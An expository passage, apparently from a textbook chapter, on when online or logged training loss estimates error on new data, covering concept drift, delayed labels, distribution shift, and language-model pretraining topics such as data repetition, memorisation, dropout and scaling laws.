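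Benczúr and colleagues point out that large databases have often taken months or years to gather, while the processes behind them changed, sometimes radically. Suppose the correct answer to a yes/no question reverses after the first 9,000 of 10,000 examples, and nothing in the input shows the date. If the examples are shuffled, the learner can do no better than follow the old rule, and its error settles at 10%, both online and on a random held-out set. On new data, which follow the reversed rule, the model is always wrong. If the learner had processed the examples in order, its online error would have jumped from about 0% to 100% at example 9,001.

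Comparing results on shuffled and ordered data can test for drift. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a 2014 method by Harel and colleagues that splits a stretch of data into training and test sets, once at random and once by time. If the data are stationary, the two splits should give similar accuracy. A clear difference indicates that the data drifted.

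Shuffling also changes what online error measures when the data are dependent. Shuffling the repeating labels raises online error from 10% to 50%, because each label no longer helps predict the next. The 50% figure is correct for independent draws, but it doesn't measure how well one could forecast the original stream.

In other cases shuffling makes the error look too low. Suppose a data set holds 1,000 frames from each of 100 films. Halfway through a shuffled pass, the learner has trained on about 500 frames of every film, so each new frame closely resembles frames it has already trained on. Online error then estimates the error on more frames from those 100 films, not on new films. To estimate the error on new films, the developer can keep each film's frames together, process the films in random order and score each whole film before training on any of it. Exact duplicates in a data set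 also make the error look too low.

### Labels that arrive late

The test-then-train protocol usually assumes that the correct answer arrives before the next example. Malialis and colleagues consider this reasonable when, for example, a banker checks every few minutes whether a card payment was fraudulent, or an expert records every few hours whether it rained. They note that the assumption may fail in real-time applications, and call any delay in receiving the answer *verification latency*.

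A late label does not bias the online error, as long as the computer stores each prediction and scores it when the label arrives. But each score describes the model that made the prediction, which may be out of date by then. If labels arrive 2,000 examples late, a model whose error has jumped to 30% makes about 600 mistakes before the first label from the new period arrives, and ADWIN would need about 140 more labels to detect the change. Delay also makes predictions worse when they rely on recent labels. In the stream of repeating labels, a learner whose latest known label is five steps old is wrong 34% of the time.

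The average error can be biased if some labels arrive sooner than others. Suppose customers report fraud within a week, but a bank labels a payment honest only after a month without a complaint. The only labels available for the past week's payments are then frauds, so if the model misses many frauds, its recent error will look much too high. The bank can avoid this by scoring only payments that are more than a month old.

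Some drift detectors monitor only the inputs, so they need no labels. D3, one of the methods that Khan and Sadaoui tested, trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. Such detectors can find virtual drift before any labels arrive, and even when the drift does not reduce accuracy. However, they tend to raise more false alarms, and they cannot detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs look the same as before.

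### When the target differs from the stream

A stream can be stationary and independent and still differ from the data on which people will use the model, in which case no estimate made from the stream alone can reveal the model's error in use. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) observed such a difference in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*. They trained models on gene activity measurements from individual human cells, taken from a large public collection covering many tissues and studies. Each measurement becomes a string of eight codes, and the model learns to predict the next code in a sequence of cells of the same type.

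Training and validation loss agreed on data from the collection itself. Sharipov and colleagues set aside 20% of the cells of each type, and most runs made at most one pass over the rest. In a representative run, the final training loss was 3.10, and the validation loss was 3.09 and still falling.

They also tracked the loss on untreated cells from a second data set, a benchmark for predicting how cells respond to interventions. This loss fell sharply in the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of the run and ended higher than it started. This happened at every model size and amount of data. The error on new cells from the training collection kept falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense.

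Sharipov and colleagues suggest that the broad mix of tissues and studies increasingly shaped the model, which worsened its performance on the narrower benchmark. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the mix. They plan to train the model further on the benchmark, and they leave open whether the rising loss means an earlier version would be a better starting point. The result shows that a developer who cares about the benchmark cannot use the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

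The sampling method also determines what the loss measures. In another comparison, Sharipov and colleagues sampled every cell type equally often instead of in proportion to its number of cells. The final validation loss was 3.61 with equal sampling and 3.09 with proportional sampling, but they warn against comparing the two figures because each run drew its validation cells with the same weights as its training cells.

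The direct remedy is to measure the error on a held-out set from the target data, if the developer can get one. If the stream and the target differ only in their proportions of known groups, the developer can instead average the online errors within each group and weight these averages by the target's proportions. For example, suppose 90% of the emails in a stream are personal, with an error of 2%, and 10% are business, with an error of 12%. The running average is about 3%, but a user whose email is half business should expect 7%. This correction fails if the errors within a group also differ between the stream and the target, for example if the target's business emails are in another language.

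## Does a language model's training loss measure its error on new text?

A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the log-loss on the token that follows. Researchers usually state this loss in *nats*, which use natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. At a loss of 4 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 1.8%.

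*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large collection of general text. The training program logs the loss on every batch. If the run uses each text only once, this loss is an online error and estimates the model's error on new text from the same collection. If the run repeats the collection, the loss from the second pass onwards is a training error, which can fall while the error on new text rises.

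### Why the logged loss is an online error

At each step, the training program records the loss on a batch of text before it updates the parameters on that batch. If the model has not trained on that text before, this is the test-then-train protocol.

The proof that an online error is unbiased treats each sequence of text as one example. Tokens within a sequence depend on one another, but this causes no bias because the parameters do not change while the model processes the sequence. The dependence does mean that a batch contains fewer independent measurements than tokens.

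The logged training loss has little sampling noise. Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained the models in *Dual-Objective Language Models* on 32 billion tokens in 8,192 steps, so each batch held about 4 million tokens, or 2,000 sequences. If the loss varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over one batch has a standard deviation of 0.011 nats. Averaging the last 50 batches reduces this to about 0.002 nats, and the model changes little over 50 steps.

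### When the logged loss and the held-out loss agree

The two losses estimate the same quantity only if the program measures both in the same way on the same kind of text.

Repeated text can make the logged training loss lower than the error on new text, because the model may already have trained on another copy of a page. The loss on a held-out set drawn at random from the same collection is also too low if copies of its pages remain in the training text. The two losses can therefore agree even when the collection contains duplicates.

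The order of the training data also affects what the loss measures. If a run processes web pages first and program code afterwards, the loss at the end is measured on code. Many training programs shuffle only within a buffer. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) used a buffer of 1,000 items for one set of models. A buffer that small would leave a collection sorted by source almost in its original order.

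The held-out set must also mix its sources in the same proportions as the training text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (Shin and Kim, 2026) trained models of the same size separately on several collections of text. The lowest held-out loss was 4.91 on Korean web text and 1.86 on code. Changing the mix therefore changes the average loss, as in the last section's example of personal and business email.

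Finally, the program must switch off anything that makes prediction harder only during training. *Dropout*, which disables a random fraction of the network's units at each step, usually makes the logged loss higher than the complete network's loss. Random-token replacement swaps some input tokens for random ones, so the logged loss measures prediction from damaged text. Some programs also add penalties to the quantity they minimise, and the comparison must exclude these.

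When these conditions hold, the two numbers should be close, as they were for the gene-activity models in the last section. Those models learned to predict the next code in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token.

### Which loss the scaling laws describe

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and number of training tokens D. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential laws for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised them in 2022 in the Chinchilla paper. Samuel and Charpentier describe Kaplan's law as one for training loss, but elsewhere they cite the same paper as an example of evaluation on held-out text. The difference matters little when the model makes only one pass through its training data.

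Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, used both kinds of loss and switched between them where the theory says one should. Their *diffusion* language models learn to fill in tokens that the program has masked at random, whereas ordinary *autoregressive* models predict the next token from the earlier ones. For single-pass runs they fitted a law to the smoothed final training loss, which is a running average of recent online errors:

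loss = 2.413 + 798.6/N^0.379 + 4604.9/D^0.378

The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. For a billion parameters and 94 billion tokens, they are about 0.31 and 0.33, which gives a total loss of 3.05.

For runs that repeated their data, Ni and colleagues fitted validation loss instead. An earlier law for this case, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, replaces D with an effective amount of data:

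D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R* a fitted constant. Each further pass adds less to D′, which never exceeds U(1 + R*). Because D′ also never falls, the law cannot predict a loss that rises with repetition, which Ni and colleagues call a flaw. According to Shin and Kim, Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such rises but did not account for them in their law.

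### The logged loss on repeated text

Shin and Kim measured the effect of repeating training data, using artificial text made from 1,024 symbols. They chose the probability of each symbol given the one before it, so they could calculate the *entropy* of the source, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach on new text from it. They trained a network with 272 million parameters for 8,000 steps, making either just under one pass over 140 million symbols or about 65 passes over 2 million.

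| Source | Entropy | Held-out loss, one pass | Training loss, 65 passes | Held-out loss, 65 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable | 1.65 | 1.69 | 0.14 | 4.06 |
| Intermediate | 5.02 | 5.09 | 0.30 | 10.02 |
| Least predictable | 6.81 | 6.88 | 0.83 | 12.47 |

The single-pass models came within 0.08 nats of the entropy. After 65 passes, the training loss was far below the entropy, which is possible only on text the model has partly memorised. On the intermediate source, the model could exactly reproduce 55% of 50-symbol stretches of its training text. Its held-out loss was 10.02, worse than the 6.93 it would have got by giving every symbol the same probability.

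An online error cannot stay below the entropy like this, because its expected value given the past is the model's generalisation error, which is never lower than the entropy. On artificial text whose entropy is known, a low enough logged loss therefore proves that the model has seen the text before. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so a developer needs held-out data to tell memorising from learning.

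You cannot tell from the training loss how much harm repetition has done. When Shin and Kim replaced 15% of input symbols with random ones during training, the loss on clean training text from the intermediate source was again 0.30, but the held-out loss was 7.32 instead of 10.02. The held-out loss was lower even though the model memorised more of its training text, reproducing 79% of the stretches exactly instead of 55%.

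### How many passes before the loss on new text rises

On real text, the number of useful passes varies widely. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters for 100 passes over 75 million tokens of filtered web text. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends 3 billion tokens for a model of this size, about 40 times as many as in this dataset. The validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at pass 16 and rose for the rest of the run, so the last 84 passes made the model worse by this measure.

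Validation loss reaches its minimum sooner when there is less training text. Shin and Kim trained models for 32 passes over 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The validation loss of the 336-million-parameter model was lowest, at 4.89, before the end of pass 5 and had risen to 7.61 by pass 32. The 134-million-parameter model's loss rose from 4.97 at about the same point to 7.80. These are single runs, but three repetitions of a 22-pass version also reached their minimum after four to five passes.

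The repeated text was the main cause of the rise in loss after the minimum. To test whether the constant learning rate in these runs also contributed, Shin and Kim lowered it gradually to a tenth of its peak over the 22 passes, and the rise shrank by only 7 to 12%.

A developer can stop training when the validation loss starts to rise, but a single bad measurement is unreliable. Shin and Kim simulated early stopping on 174 runs, with a measurement every 250 or 300 steps. Stopping at the first measurement without improvement missed the lowest loss in 79 runs, by up to 0.65 nats. Waiting for five such measurements missed it in two runs, by at most 0.01 nats.

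Changing the task slightly on each pass delays the minimum. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, all of which they switched off for validation:

- Replacing 15% of input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum from 4.015 to 3.841 and moved it to pass 28.
- Reading half of the sequences from right to left gave 3.910 at pass 32.
- Usually predicting the next token, but sometimes one up to five places ahead, gave 3.870 at pass 60.
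- Combining all three, with only 5% random tokens, gave the best result, 3.805 at pass 68.

Some combinations worked badly. Using 15% random tokens with the more distant targets gave a minimum of 3.995, hardly better than the baseline. Chen and colleagues suggest that random tokens destroy the nearby context needed to predict further ahead.

Diffusion models vary their task automatically, because each pass masks different tokens. Ni and colleagues trained about 24,000 of them, with different model sizes, amounts of text and numbers of passes, and fitted a formula to 23,145 of the runs. (Their introduction gives 21,345 runs.) For any model and any amount of text, the validation loss fell and then rose as the passes increased. The number of passes before the rise grew roughly as

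U^0.39 / N^0.55

The number of passes allowed therefore rises by about 31% when the amount of text doubles and falls by about 32% when the model doubles in size. The formula gives 430 passes for a model with 400 million parameters and a billion tokens of text. But Samuel and Charpentier's autoregressive models, with 470 million parameters, were already overfitting after 32 passes over a billion tokens.

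The larger predictions need caution. Ni and colleagues calculate that a model with 10 billion parameters could make 1,098 passes over a trillion tokens, but that would mean processing about 4,000 times as many tokens as the largest data sets in their single-pass experiments contained. They also report that the formula tends to overestimate the best number of passes. In some long runs the loss rose and then fell again, and they left this second fall out of the fit.

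### Some strings are memorised before the loss reaches its minimum

A model can memorise some of its training text while its validation loss, an average over many texts, is still falling. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the losses of two models on the same string, one trained on data that included the string and the other on the same data without it. This applies the comparison used to define algorithmic stability to one string at a time.

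They count a string as memorised once its training loss falls below the lowest loss it reaches when left out of the training data. Up to that point, a model could have predicted the string equally well by learning from other text. They mostly used strings from artificial grammars, whose rules and frequencies they controlled, and a model with 7 billion parameters. They followed three strings closely. The rarest counted as memorised first and the most frequent last, because the rest of the data already teaches a model most of what it needs to predict a frequent string.

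The average test loss was often lowest after the model had memorised some, and often many, of its training strings. The training loss is therefore not a fair estimate of error on new text, even when training stops at the best validation loss, because the model has already memorised some of the text used to compute it.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Collections of web text usually contain some documents many times and most only once. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run, 90% of the training tokens came from documents used once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents repeated R times and mixed at random into the rest. The pool shrank as R grew, so the number of repeated tokens stayed the same. The researchers measured the loss on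 about 150 million tokens held out from both parts.

The held-out loss was highest at an intermediate R, where it was 1.0 to 4.2% above that of a run without repetition. It peaked with a pool of about 50,000 tokens replayed 1,400 times for the smallest model, and 4.5 million tokens replayed 155 times for the largest. A plausible reason is that a model can memorise a tiny pool with little of its capacity, and learns from a large, rarely repeated pool almost as it would from fresh text. A pool of intermediate size may be small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it does not depend on the design of language models.

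Loss falls slowly as computing increases, so a small increase in loss represents a large waste of computing. The largest model's worst run did only as well as a run without repetition that used 67% as much computing. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the run would have wasted 10% of its computing. The 67% figure is approximate because Chudnovsky and colleagues converted loss into computing with a curve fitted to six runs.

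The logged loss would probably hide this damage. According to the fitted curve, the largest model's held-out loss was about 2.93 without repetition and 3.01 in the worst case. If the model had learned the pool almost perfectly by the end, its logged loss would be about 0.9 × 3.01 = 2.71, which would look better than the clean run's. A developer could detect the damage by averaging the loss separately over documents the model has and has not seen before.

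The number of repeats that does the most harm is almost inversely proportional to model size, falling as N^(−0.96). Extrapolated to about 60 billion parameters, the fitted formula puts this number at one use per document, which is no repetition at all. The trend must therefore break down by that size, and these experiments do not show how much a few copies of a document harm such large models.

### Why dropout hurts in a single pass

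Dropout was long a standard remedy for overfitting. Liu and colleagues tested it in single-pass pretraining on BERT, which fills in masked words, and on Pythia models with 160 million or 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They compared no dropout with rates of 10% or 30%, and also tried using dropout only for the first 35% of training. The models without dropout had the lowest loss on withheld text. They also did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and slightly better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the largest model, a 15% rate did less harm than 30%.

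Liu and colleagues make no theoretical claim, but their result fits the theory of single-pass training. When every batch is fresh, SGD already follows the gradient of the generalisation error on average, so dropout has no reuse of examples to counteract. Dropout still has a drawback, because the gradient is computed on a network with missing units instead of the full network that people will use.

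Regularisation can still help in a single pass. In the number-guessing problem, the learner used each of its ten numbers once, and a penalty lowered the generalisation error because ten numbers were too few to estimate the mean precisely. Pretraining has far more data, but also far more parameters to learn.

The effect of other forms of regularisation also depends on how often training repeats the data. Shin and Kim found that random-token replacement raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats in their single-pass runs on artificial text. On Korean and Japanese web text, it raised the lowest loss by 0.06 nats in two-pass runs but lowered it by 0.10 to 0.17 nats in eight-pass runs. Ni and colleagues report that weight decay helped their diffusion models little in one pass but was useful in long runs over the same data.

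Dropout helps once the text repeats. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same group trained autoregressive models with a billion parameters for 96 passes over a billion tokens, and dropout improved their benchmark scores. Masking 10% of the input tokens also improved the scores, but masking most of the tokens made them collapse.

### Loss on new text and skill at tasks

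People use language models to answer questions and write programs, and the loss on new text is only an indirect measure of how well a model does this. Loss and task performance usually improve together. In Samuel and Charpentier's experiments, every model processed 32 billion tokens, but the number of passes over the same text varied. They averaged scores on nine tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Autoregressive models scored 26.1 after a single pass over the full text, 22.0 after 32 passes over a 32nd of it, and 9.4 after 128 passes over a 128th.

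But task scores can keep improving after the validation loss starts to rise. Ni and colleagues saw this in an autoregressive model with a billion parameters that made 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. They attribute it to multiple-choice tests, where the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose the correct answer has a total loss of 20 nats and a wrong one 21. If further training raises these to 26 and 30, the model predicts both answers worse but favours the correct one by a wider margin. In the experiment, the losses on correct and incorrect answers both rose, and the difference between them kept growing. Ni and colleagues suspect that repetition makes the model overconfident about some stretches of text, which log-loss penalises heavily.

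A rising validation loss can still coincide with worse performance, so it is not generally safe to ignore. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on 100 million tokens of mathematics, for up to 180 passes. Accuracy on mathematical problems peaked at about 50 passes, then fell sharply as the validation loss began to rise. The loss on the easiest half of the tokens to predict stayed near zero, while the loss on the hardest quarter fell and then rose markedly.

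The two results may differ because the tasks differ. In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer only has to score higher than the others, whereas one wrong step in a written solution can spoil everything after it. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the hard-to-predict tokens are the decisive steps of the reasoning. But the type of task cannot be the whole explanation, because Ni and colleagues also found that scores on writing code usually declined later than one would expect from the validation loss.

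Validation loss is also an unreliable way to rank similar models. Chen and colleagues tested eight of their models on five benchmarks. The baseline had the highest loss and the lowest average score, 41.0%. The model with the lowest loss averaged 42.9%, but the best average, 43.3%, came from the model with the fourth-lowest loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that differences this small may be noise. Ni and colleagues found a clearer conflict between loss and benchmark scores when they trained models on text of low, medium and high quality. Scores improved with quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. Their validation text came from a different collection, so this loss partly measured how closely the training text resembled that collection.

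Training loss is even less informative about when a particular skill appears. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for roughly one pass over its data. They gave each version brief extra training in following instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They also identified training texts on which the loss had become low and stable, and matched them with similar test questions. Performance on the questions improved only after the loss on the related texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material.

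The sudden improvements in the graphs are partly a product of how Li and colleagues grouped the test questions, which was by the point at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly. The ten versions also give only a rough idea of timing. The delay still shows that a model can keep learning to use one kind of text after its loss on that text has levelled off, so a developer who wants to know whether a model can solve equations has to test it on equations.
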